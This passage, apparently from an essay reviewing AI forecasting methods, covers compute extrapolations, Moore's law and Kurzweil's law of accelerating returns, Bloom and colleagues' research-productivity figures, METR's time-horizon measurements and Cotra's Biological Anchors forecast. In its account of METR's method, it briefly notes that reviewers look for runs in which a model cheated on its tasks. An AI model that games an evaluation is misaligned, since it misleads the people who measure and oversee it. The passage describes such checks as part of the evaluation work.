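Together they give 10^53 times as much compute. OpenAI's GPT-3, the frontier model when Xu was writing, took about 10^23 calculations to train, so the largest training run in 2392 would use about 10^76. Xu acknowledged that this exceeds physical limits. It is also vastly more than he thought evolution had needed to produce human brains. The 142-year extrapolation implies about 10^43 calculations, which he considered more arguable but still extremely high.

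He concluded that people should doubt the straight line. If an expert's sense of progress speeds up as compute multiplies, most of the perceived distance is covered in the last few tenfold increases. He pointed to chimpanzees, which appeared after more than 99% of the history of evolution and more than 90% of the growth in brain size. Few people would rate an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities as 90% of the way to a human.

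A defender of Hanson could answer that compute may not be the bottleneck. Perhaps researchers would not know how to build general AI even with unlimited compute, and need the 372 years to find the ideas. General AI would then not require the 10^53, which is just how much compute would accumulate while they search. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a discussion of Nick Bostrom's book, gives this some support. It calls software "a substantial bottleneck", which tends to improve less smoothly than hardware and is harder to measure. A commenter on Overcoming Bias, Hanson's blog, defended him differently, suggesting that typical AI problems may get exponentially harder with size, so exponentially growing hardware would produce only linear progress.

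The answer weakens Xu's argument but does not restore support for the date. With far more compute than evolution used, researchers could in principle search for a working design by trial and error, unless evolution had been extraordinarily lucky. Hanson has suggested that better hardware drives much of the progress in algorithms, because it lets researchers try ideas that previously needed too much computing power. That makes it awkward for him to treat hardware and algorithms as separate.

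Natural language processing provides a partial test of the straight line. In 2013, Cardie estimated that the field had come 20% of the way to human-level ability in twenty years, a rate that would complete the distance in 2093. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tested AI systems against the abilities of a well-educated adult and gave OpenAI's GPT-5 full marks for reading and writing. Their test does not cover everything in Cardie's field, but the straight line was probably wrong by decades in this area.

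### One test, several dates

Hendrycks and colleagues score AI systems from 0 to 100%, where 100% is general AI. The score gives equal weight to ten broad abilities, including reasoning, mathematics, memory and vision, taken from a leading theory of human intelligence. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5 scored 57%.

The two models came out about 29 months apart, and a straight line through their scores reaches 100% in early 2029. But both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning and retaining new information. A system could therefore score up to 90% on this scale without any of that ability. The measured rate of progress on it is zero, so if general AI requires it, dividing the distance by the rate gives no date.

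Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, recalculated the scores so that strengths could not make up for weaknesses so easily. A geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a score near zero lowers the result far more than it would in an ordinary average. A harmonic mean lowers it further. Fourati averaged over the whole range from the ordinary mean to the harmonic one, which gave GPT-4 7% and GPT-5 24%. A straight line through these two scores reaches 100% in the middle of 2036, more than seven years later than a line through the original scores, although the models and test results are the same.

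If the forecaster assumes exponential growth instead, the plain average reaches 100% in mid-2027 and Fourati's measure in mid-2028. Two data points are too few to tell which curve is right, and a score capped at 100% cannot keep growing exponentially. The project's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, ten months after Hendrycks and colleagues published their scores, so there is no third point. Fourati's measure could also rise suddenly. When he simulated raising GPT-5's memory score from 0 to 30%, with the other nine abilities unchanged, the overall score rose substantially.

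### A speedboat on the Pacific

All of these estimates leave out abilities that nobody has tried to measure. In late 2024, Steve Newman argued in Second Thoughts' *AI is Racing Forward* that there are many such abilities, so general AI is further off than it looks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said that anyone who eyeballs the rate at which capabilities are rising will think general AI could arrive by 2026 or 2027, while critics thought AI was levelling off. Newman thought both sides were arguing only about speed. He compared AI to a speedboat crossing the Pacific that people imagine is crossing a lake.

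Newman listed five tasks that people could not yet give to an AI: running a third-grade class, writing a novel with a tight plot, finding out why a team underperforms, designing a marketing campaign and swapping memories with an old friend. Some of these seem unfair, since an AI has no body to put in a classroom and no shared past with the friend. Newman replied that this was his point, because people test AI on tasks that need little context and have clear right answers, such as the bar exam rather than legal practice. These are also the easiest tasks to train it on. He imagined a robot that wins Olympic gold in skiing, gymnastics and swimming and seems likely to sweep the Games, until someone notices that it has never faced an opponent or played with teammates.

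If progress is exponential, a long distance alone would not delay general AI by much, because a threshold 1,000 times higher takes only ten more doublings. Newman's case is stronger if some of the missing abilities do not improve along with the measured ones. He offered as a precedent o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, whose ability to sustain a long chain of reasoning came from a new training approach and not from greater scale. If general AI needs several more breakthroughs of that kind, the wait depends on how long researchers take to find each one, which cannot be inferred from a doubling time measured on existing tests.

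One reader objected that most of the examples had little to do with intelligence. The reader wrote that an AI would probably do a decent job of finding out what was wrong with a team if it had the team's emails and messages, and that it could reminisce if it had years of photos and texts. The objection is fair for the classroom and the old friend, but it doesn't apply to the novel, which requires neither a body nor private records.

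AI has now attempted some of the untried tasks. In mid-2026, Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* described a real café and a real shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork on their own. That is close to Newman's underperforming team, so he was too pessimistic if he thought such tasks would stay beyond AI for long, though he was right that they would be hard. Wiblin reports that models still struggle with complex real-world tasks, even though they now complete software tasks that would take a professional a full day. A reader of Second Thoughts, commenting on a 2025 follow-up by Newman, noted that the AI agents in his examples lost track of things like net profit and the cost of their stock. The agents seemed to recognize that discounts were a bad idea but did not reliably act on it.

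The pattern in software also fits Newman's argument about testing. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, AI systems can now do very large software engineering tasks when the results are easy to check. Newman had named long-term memory as something that might not come from scaling up existing systems, and GPT-5's score of zero on long-term memory in October 2025 is consistent with this. The test results do not show whether newer models would do better.

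In spring 2026 Newman pointed to revenue as another sign of the gap. He put the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at around $60 billion, which he thought astonishingly high for such a young technology but astonishingly low for AI as capable as its test scores implied. However, low revenue may reflect slow adoption as much as missing abilities. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) points out that companies still have to redesign their work, and employees have to decide when to trust the systems. If the threshold is the work AI actually does in the economy, rather than the work it could do, the date also depends on how quickly people make those changes.

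Newman compared the computers of 1975 with those of 2025 in *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* (Second Thoughts, December 2025), and judged that AI was closer to general AI than to where it started. By Hanson's formula, if AI covered more than half the distance in those fifty years, the rest would take less than fifty, even without acceleration. Newman himself estimated that AI more adaptable than people would arrive within fifty years, and "conceivably much, much less".

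## What Moore's law can and cannot show

Counting doublings gives a date for general AI only if the doubling continues. People who expect it to continue have usually cited Moore's law, the best-known exponential trend in technology.

### Transistors, prices and budgets

In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, noticed that the number of components on an integrated circuit had been doubling every year. He expected this to go on for at least another ten years, which would put 65,000 components on a chip by 1975. In 1975 he revised the forecast: the number would double every year until about 1980 and every two years after that. Moore's law now usually means doubling every two years. (The often-quoted figure of eighteen months comes from the Intel executive David House, who was talking about chip performance.)

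For decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a pace that multiplies the number by about three million between 1971 and 2014. Chip designers report that the industry has fallen behind that pace since around 2010. In 2022 Jensen Huang of Nvidia considered Moore's law dead, while Pat Gelsinger, then head of Intel, thought it was alive. Transistors cannot shrink below the size of a few atoms, and each generation of chips costs more to make. The price of a chip factory has doubled about every four years and reached about $14 billion by 2015. *Below the Surface* (2026), a study of the pressures on science, notes that physical limits and rising costs act together and are hard to separate.

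AI developers buy calculations rather than transistors, and the price of a calculation also depends on how fast the transistors switch and how well engineers arrange them. For decades, until the mid-2000s, smaller transistors could run faster without producing more heat per unit of area, so computing power grew faster than the transistor count. The number of calculations a computer can do with a given amount of energy doubled about every 1.6 years in the second half of the twentieth century, but only about every 2.6 years after 2000.

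The compute used to train the largest AI models has grown much faster than Moore's law, because developers have also spent far more on each model. Suppose the price of a calculation halves every two years and a developer triples its budget every year. After ten years, the developer can buy almost 1.9 million times as much compute. Cheaper calculations account for a factor of 32 and the bigger budget for a factor of 59,049. A slowdown in Moore's law would have little effect on this developer's compute growth while its budget kept growing.

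### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil thought Moore's law was one episode in a longer trend. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he plotted the speed that $1,000 would buy in 49 well-known calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Speed per dollar grew exponentially, and the doubling time shortened from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to about one year by 2000.

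He explained the trend in four steps:

1. People use each generation of technology to build the next, so progress speeds up.
2. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people invest more in improving it, which speeds progress up again.
3. Any particular technology eventually exhausts its potential.
4. People then switch to a different technology, and exponential growth continues.

Kurzweil counted five technologies in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law covers only the last. He expected it to end by 2019, when three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, would take over.

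He also gave a simple mathematical model, which he repeated in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. Let *V* be the computing power that a fixed sum buys and *W* the knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumed that *V* is proportional to *W*, and that *W* grows at a rate proportional to *V*. It follows that

*dW*/*dt* = *k* × *W*

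for some constant *k*, which is exponential growth. If spending on computing also grows exponentially, the growth rate itself rises.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power. If knowledge grew in proportion to the square root of computing power, computers would still help design better computers and progress would never stop, but each doubling would take about 41% longer than the one before.

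To turn a forecast of computing power into a forecast of AI, Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, based on 100 billion neurons, each with 1,000 connections that each perform 200 calculations per second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by about 2023. He acknowledged that the estimate could be badly wrong, but said that even errors of orders of magnitude would shift his dates by only "a relatively small number of years". According to his formula, if the brain performed a thousand times as many calculations, the date would move to about 2032.

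The arithmetic is right, because a thousandfold error is only ten doublings. But the conclusion holds only if computing power per dollar keeps doubling about once a year until the later date, whatever happens to the technology behind it. With a doubling time of two and a half years, the same error would move the date by 25 years. Computing power must also be the last thing missing, since a forecaster who knew exactly how fast the brain calculates would still not know when anyone could write the software.

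The rate matters even more to Kurzweil's date for the Singularity, his name for a period of change too fast for unenhanced humans to follow. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the calculation in his 2005 book, in which $1,000 buys 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s and 10^26 by the mid-2040s. That is about thirty doublings in about thirteen years, or one roughly every five months. If computing power per dollar doubled every year from the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second in the early 2060s. If it doubled every two years, that would happen in the early 2090s. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes Kurzweil as treating his law as proof that the Singularity is inevitable. Even if it were inevitable, its arrival in 2045 would require the doubling time to keep getting shorter.

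### The complexity brake

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves published a reply to Kurzweil in *MIT Technology Review*. They argued that general AI would need much smarter software, and that running existing software faster would not be enough. They thought nobody could write such software without first understanding human cognition, which scientists had barely begun to do.

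Allen and Greaves thought this understanding would come slowly because of what they called the *complexity brake*. As scientists learn more about a natural system such as the brain, they need ever more specialised knowledge and complicated theories to get further, so progress tends to slow. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* recounts their comparison with a bird, whose flight could not be simulated from a complete diagram of its anatomy without also knowing how the parts work together.

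*Kurzweil responds* (Kurzweil, 2011) complained that Allen had cited only the 2001 essay and ignored the book, which Kurzweil had written partly to answer the charge that software was stagnating while hardware improved rapidly. According to AI Impacts, the book argued that the resolution of brain scans was doubling every year, that databases of brain measurements were growing about as fast, and that working models of parts of the brain followed soon after the data. But understanding does not grow as fast as data. Kurzweil often cited the Human Genome Project, which finished slightly early although critics had expected it to take thousands of years. Sequencing a genome is an unusually favourable case, because the last tenth is about as hard as the first and it is clear when the work is finished.

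Kurzweil also argued that the brain cannot be as complicated as it looks, because its design has to fit into the genome, which compresses to only tens of millions of bytes. The biologist P. Z. Myers had already rejected this argument in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* (2010), saying that the genome starts a process that takes in more information at every stage, so its size doesn't limit the complexity of the result. Similarly, counting the transistors in an Intel processor would not show how much information it takes to create every operating system and computer game.

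Myers was right about the brain, but engineers do not necessarily have to design the finished system. The program that trains a language model is tiny compared with the trained model, which gets most of its complexity from its training text. Developers built these models without the scientific understanding of cognition that Allen and Greaves thought they would need. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lists building a brain equivalent from scratch among the routes the two considered, and they underestimated how far people could get that way.

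Kurzweil expected computers to match human intelligence by the end of the 2020s, which looks far more accurate today than "a very long time", the forecast of his critics Allen and Greaves. In 2001 he also suggested that computers would be able to read and model documents by the second decade of the century, and could then work through all of the world's literature. He thought copying the design of the brain was the most compelling way to get the software, but developers got it another way. AI Impacts points out that he never measured progress in software in years or compared it with progress in hardware, so he had no good reason to expect both to be ready at the same time. The success of language models shows that plentiful computing power helps researchers find software, but not how long they will take to find whatever is still missing.

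### S-curves and trends chosen afterwards

Another objection is that exponential growth always ends. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* gives the textbook example of bacteria, which multiply exponentially until they reach the side of the dish. Their numbers then either level off, following an S-curve, or collapse. Moore accepted the general point in a 2004 remark that Kurzweil quoted at the head of the epilogue to *The Singularity Is Near*: "No exponential is forever . . . but we can delay 'forever.'"

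Kurzweil agreed that rabbits in Australia eventually run out of food and space. But he argued that technology as a whole draws on the tools that earlier progress has produced and the ingenuity of people in a changing market, which are much harder to exhaust. He thought physical limits on computation would not matter in this century.

Even if every computing technology has a successor, the successor has to be ready on time. Engineers already had transistors when they could no longer shrink vacuum tubes without losing the vacuum, but nothing guarantees that the next technology will be ready when the current one reaches its limit. A ten-year gap between two technologies would delay every later date by ten years. Kurzweil's formula gives a slightly shorter delay for a thousandfold underestimate of the computing power needed to match the brain, so a forecast based on doublings can be more vulnerable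 to an interruption than to a large error about the threshold.

It is unclear whether the change of technology that Kurzweil expected by 2019 has happened. Manufacturers now stack memory cells in layers and build transistors that rise above the surface of the chip. These designs resemble his three-dimensional circuits, but they still use silicon. An updated version of his chart ends with a series of Nvidia graphics processors, which do many calculations in parallel. These chips could count as a sixth technology or a late stage of the fifth, and Kurzweil gave no rule for deciding which, so his law is hard to test.

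Exponential growth is easy to find after the fact, because anyone who searches through enough technologies will find some that grew rapidly for a century. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* objects that Kurzweil selected trends that suit him and left out technologies that did not follow the law. Airliners, for example, are no faster today than in the 1970s, and no new kind of engine has put their speed back on an exponential path.

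The sample is small even within computing. Five technologies give four changeovers, all successful. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a probability from a few cases, adds one success and one failure to the record, which gives the next changeover a 5 in 6 chance of success. That is encouraging but well short of a law, and the estimate doesn't correct for the fact that computing was picked because it did so well.

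Moore's forecasts are better evidence than Kurzweil's chart, because Moore made them in advance and they came true. But chip makers adopted his forecast as a target and planned their research around it, so the steady trend partly reflects how much they were willing to spend to meet that target.

### Eighteen times the effort

Bloom, Jones and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

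Bloom and colleagues set out the method in a 2017 working paper. They treated growth as the product of research effort and research productivity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses a constant growth rate of 35% a year for the number of transistors on a chip, which means doubling about every two years. It measures research effort as the number of researchers that 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment manufacturers could have hired with their research spending, at the wages of highly educated workers. Between 1971 and 2014 that number rose by a factor of 18 while the growth rate stayed the same, so research productivity must have fallen by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year.

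The size of the fall depends on whose research counts:

| Research counted | Fall in productivity, 1971–2014 | Time for productivity to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 10.3 years |
| Narrow: spending weighted by each firm's share of semiconductor patents | 8-fold | 14.5 years |
| Broad: all research by chip firms, with less weight on conglomerates | 26-fold | 9.1 years |
| Intel only, narrow | 347-fold | 5.1 years |

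The figure for Intel is misleading on its own, because Intel was a small, young company in 1971, with only 0.4% of the industry's research spending. The other figures all indicate a large fall. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that they might have missed some early research, which would exaggerate the fall. They also consider that researchers may increasingly duplicate one another's work. Halving the growth rate of research effort to allow for this, which they call an extreme adjustment, would still leave a fall of more than fourfold.

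Measuring research productivity by exponential growth is also open to question. In a comment on an earlier draft of Bloom and colleagues' paper, Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objected that exponential growth should not be the default just because it is easy to write down. In absolute terms, researchers became more productive. For the same effort, they added about 165,000 times as many transistors to a chip each year in 2014 as in 1971. Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title, and that is the right question for forecasts that count doublings.

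Their result also counts against Kurzweil's model. Chip designers in 2014 had far better computers than their predecessors in 1971, as his first step requires, but they still needed much more money and many more people to maintain the same growth rate.

### What "keep going" would have meant

Harris said, "we just need to keep going". The history of Moore's law makes it possible to estimate what would have happened if chip makers had kept going without increasing their effort.

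Bloom and colleagues suggest that productivity fell because ideas become harder to find as research advances. A simple formula that fits their main estimate is

growth rate = 35% × *E* × *A*^(−0.194)

where *E* is research effort and *A* is chip density, both relative to 1971. By 2014, *E* was 18 and *A* was about three million. Raising three million to the power of −0.194 gives about 1/18, which cancels the extra effort and leaves growth at 35%.

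If the industry had held its effort at the 1971 level, chip density would have grown about 1,100-fold by 2014 instead of three-million-fold, or about 10 doublings instead of 21 or 22. The industry would have reached the actual 2014 density in about 2224, after some 250 years instead of 43, and each doubling would by then have taken 36 years. Harris would still be right that progress eventually reaches the goal, but constant effort would not have given a constant rate, and most of the wait would have come from the slowdown.

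The same figures also fit a less favourable assumption, that productivity falls by 6.8% a year regardless of what people have already discovered. If effort had stayed at its 1971 level, density would then have doubled fewer than eight times in total and would never have reached that of 2014 chips. Because density grew at a steady rate over time, the record of Moore's law cannot show which assumption is right. The first assumption is more plausible, since it is hard to see why ideas should become scarcer merely because years pass.

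Harris was right that his argument does not need Moore's law. General AI could still arrive eventually if chips improved much more slowly, provided that it is achievable and people keep working on it. The analogy with Moore's law supports the narrower, more practical claim that an industry can sustain exponential growth for about half a century, through many changes of method, if it keeps adding money and researchers. Bloom and colleagues also found falling research productivity in crop yields and medicine, so it would be unwise to assume that AI research is exempt.

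## What measured trends and past forecasts show

Moore's law describes chips, but a forecaster of general AI needs a similar record of what AI systems can do. The best-known one comes from METR, a nonprofit research group that has estimated the time horizons of leading models since 2025. Some forecasts of general AI are also old enough that we can see how they went wrong.

### How METR measures a time horizon

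Most AI tests make a poor long-term record. Models soon get nearly full marks, and researchers then write a harder test on a different scale. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, got round this by grading each task by how long it takes a person. METR now works as follows:

1. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' relevant experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed.
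2. It gives the same tasks to an AI model equipped with tools, six times each. Automatic checks score the results, and reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated.
3. It fits a logistic curve to the results, which falls from near 100% success on very short tasks to near 0% on very long ones. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time on average, but its chance of success varies widely among tasks of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

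### From minutes to hours

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and estimated new doubling times of 196 days for models released since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024.

The choice of tasks accounts for some of the apparent speed. With the old tasks, the doubling time was 165 days measured from 2023 and 109 days measured from 2024. The new tasks lowered the estimates for early versions of GPT-4 and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend between them steeper.

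| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours | |

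(The first four estimates date from January 2026. METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March, so its current figures differ somewhat.)

Going from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours takes about eight doublings. They took about three years, or roughly four and a half months each.

The intervals widen towards the bottom of the table because METR is running out of tasks that the best models fail. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left METR with little to set an upper limit. The interval for Opus 4.6 covers almost four doublings, or 15 months of progress at four months per doubling, so the estimate cannot show whether progress sped up in early 2026.

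The suite has only 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of them and estimated the length of the others. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

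Newer figures are indirect. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, describes Benjamin Todd's estimate that the strongest available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd started from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Among the models METR has measured, the 80% time horizon doubled with about every five-point rise in Epoch's index. Nobody has checked whether this relation holds beyond 16 hours.

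### A working month and a working year

A horizon of 16 hours is 3.4 doublings short of a working month of 167 hours, and seven doublings short of a working year of 2,000 hours. The wait is the number of doublings times the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Wait for a working month | Wait for a working year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | 1.7 years |
| 4 months | 14 months | 2.3 years |
| 7 months | 24 months | 4.1 years |

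Counting from spring 2026, the month-long horizon would arrive between early 2027 and spring 2028, and the year-long one between about the end of 2027 and spring 2030. The dates on METR's scale could be somewhat earlier, since 16 hours is a lower bound, or quite different if the doubling time changes.

METR made a similar projection in 2025, expecting models to reach a one-month horizon between late 2028 and early 2031, according to Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025). All three dates in the table are earlier, even the one that uses the old doubling time of seven months, because they start from a longer horizon than the old trend predicted. On that trend, the one-hour horizon of early 2025 should have grown to about four hours by spring 2026. The best model reached at least 16 hours, which put it at least two doublings, or 14 months, ahead.

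Some people use this trend directly to estimate a date for general AI. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that horizons now grow about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It expects growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, as developers become less able to shift compute into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Even so, it says the current rate suggests a median of about three years to general AI.

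At the fast pace, the 5.3-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 would grow 1,000-fold in three years, to about 5,300 hours, which is more than two working years. At the slow pace, it would grow 27-fold, to about 143 hours, which is less than a working month. A forecaster who considers both the pace and the date settled therefore has to say which of these horizons would count as general AI.

### Whether a long horizon would be general AI

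Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar, because current AI's main weakness is unreliability. METR also publishes horizons for 80% success, and Naam gives about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview. That is two doublings below 16 hours, so requiring 80% success would add six to 14 months to each wait in the table.

Marcus would like to see results at 95% or 99%. METR says it would need many more very short tasks to measure a 99% horizon accurately. A logistic curve through the two figures for Mythos (50% at 16 hours and 80% at four, with task length on a logarithmic scale) gives 99% success at only about ten minutes, though this extrapolates far beyond those figures. METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow about as fast as the 50% horizon, as the 80% horizon has done. If so, requiring 99% instead of 50% would delay the date by six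 to seven doublings, or a little over two years at four months each. The 99% standard is also stricter than the one METR applies to people, since METR averages only their successful attempts.

The kind of task matters more. Marcus notes that the graph covers only software development and does not show that Mythos could watch a new two-hour film and discuss the plot sensibly. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other areas, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, often with less robust data. METR found similar exponential trends there but very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If all areas improve at the same rate, a threshold that every area must reach would be met only once the area with the shortest horizon reached it.

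In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that METR's tasks are unrealistic even as software work. Because a program scores every result, the tasks leave little room for judgement. Models do not have to coordinate or compete with anyone, few tasks require efficient use of a limited resource, and few have severe consequences for a mistake. He also considers METR's human sample biased and too small.

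METR accepts much of the criticism about realism. It found that models do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. It also says that a task's length is closer to the time a new employee would need than to the time someone who knows the project would need. An eight-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model can do what an experienced employee does in a day.

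Naam uses data from AI companies' own work to estimate the size of this gap. He finds that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. The horizons he derives from capability scores are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if it stayed constant, it would delay any given horizon on real work by about 20 months at four months per doubling. Naam believes the gap is growing, which would mean that forecasters have the rate wrong as well as the starting point.

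OpenAI's figures show the rate less clearly than this suggests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents thus did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, so their 50% horizon must have at least roughly doubled in seven months. That is no slower than METR's original trend. But Naam finds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Success also varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one.

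General AI may not need a horizon of years. The blogger Scott Alexander notes that many people may stay at an AI company for less than a year, and that a chain of such employees can still do valuable work. METR's concept of a task limits this argument, because a task counts as long only if nobody can easily split it up. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A year-long horizon would be strong evidence that AI could take over most self-contained software projects, but much weaker evidence about work that depends on other people or that a program cannot score.

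### A forecast that came out twenty years late

The best-known AI forecast of the early 2020s was Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, usually called Biological Anchors. It put the median date for transformative AI at around 2050 and did not use time horizons measured in this way. Alexander examined what went wrong with the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten.

Cotra asked how much compute a developer would need to train such an AI, and when somebody would have that much. She based the requirement on comparisons with biology, the "anchors" of the name. For some, she started from the computing power of the human brain and varied how far ahead the AI had to plan. For another, she counted all the calculations in animal brains over the history of evolution, treating every animal except nematodes, a kind of worm, as negligible. She then took a weighted average of the results.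 Alexander describes the requirement as twelve orders of magnitude, or twelve tenfold increases, above GPT-3's 10^23 calculations.

Cotra turned the distance into a date by estimating how fast developers would increase their spending, how fast the price of compute would fall, and how fast algorithmic progress would reduce the amount needed. Multiplying these three rates gives the growth of *effective compute*, which counts better algorithms as extra compute. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

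John Crox later compared these assumptions with data from the research group Epoch for 2020 to 2025:

| Growth per year | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch's data |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for training | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

(The 2.8 follows from the two figures below it.)

When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, its forecast for general AI moved from 2043 to 2030. Simple division gives a similar shift, since twelve tenfold increases in effective compute take almost 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year but less than 12 years at 10.7-fold. Alexander attributes the change mainly to algorithmic progress, which was 200% a year instead of 30%. On a logarithmic scale, this accounts for about three quarters of the difference between the two growth rates.

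Cotra had based this estimate mostly on one study of image recognition, in which a 2019 model needed 44 times less compute than a 2012 model to do equally well. The compute needed had halved about every 16 months, so efficiency had grown by about 68% a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers can work directly on a narrow test but had no such test for transformative AI. Later research found that methods improve much faster on hard tasks, where more improvements remain. The unadjusted 68% would have been closer, but still far too low.

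She had said that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist criticized her at the time for focusing on the wrong parts. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for quantities such as algorithmic progress instead of ranges that change over time. The model gave less than a 10% chance of arrival dates as early as today's median forecast.

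### Was the requirement wrong too?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, had rejected the method itself. He did not trust the anchors and expected researchers to find new approaches that would make the calculation irrelevant.

David Schneider-Joseph made a more specific objection to the requirement in a comment relayed by Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had assumed that the AI methods of 2020 were about 300 times worse than the brain (2.5 orders of magnitude), give or take a factor of ten. She based this number on comparisons between technology and nature, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most of these comparisons would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later, so they could hardly measure how good the methods of 2020 were.

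Alexander responds to doubts about the anchors by arguing that the highest and lowest ones cancel out. Keeping only the anchor he finds most plausible, a human brain that plans over hours to days, barely changes the result. The strange anchors therefore had little effect, but the remaining one could still be wrong, and Schneider-Joseph's objection applies to it as well.

Removing the 300-fold penalty would bring the date forward by about 4.5 years at the growth rate Cotra expected, or by 2.4 years at the rate Epoch measured. In the same simple calculation, correcting the growth rate brings it forward by about ten years. So the rate explains more of the gap between the 2020 forecast and today's forecasts than the requirement does, unless the requirement was wrong by much more than a factor of 300.

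The compute requirement may have been too high. At 10.7-fold a year, effective compute would have grown about a millionfold between 2020 and 2026, which is half of the twelve tenfold increases required. If Greg Brockman is right that general AI arrived with GPT-6 Astra, the requirement was about a million times too high. Otherwise, nobody yet knows how far off it was. Alexander's corrected date of 2030 matches what many people now expect, but it remains unconfirmed.

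The two explanations are also hard to separate. Since 2024, developers have improved results by letting models compute for longer before they answer. Alexander sees this as a small deviation from a mostly predictable trend, not the kind of breakthrough Yudkowsky expected. But it made models more capable without a matching increase in training compute, the quantity Cotra's requirement referred to. Forecasters could describe that gain either as faster algorithmic progress or as a drop in the requirement.

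### Forecasts made in 2026

By 2022 Cotra had brought her date for transformative AI forward to 2040, but some of her later forecasts also underestimated the pace of progress. In January 2026 she predicted AI progress for the year, and within weeks she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that her expectations for software engineering already felt much too conservative.

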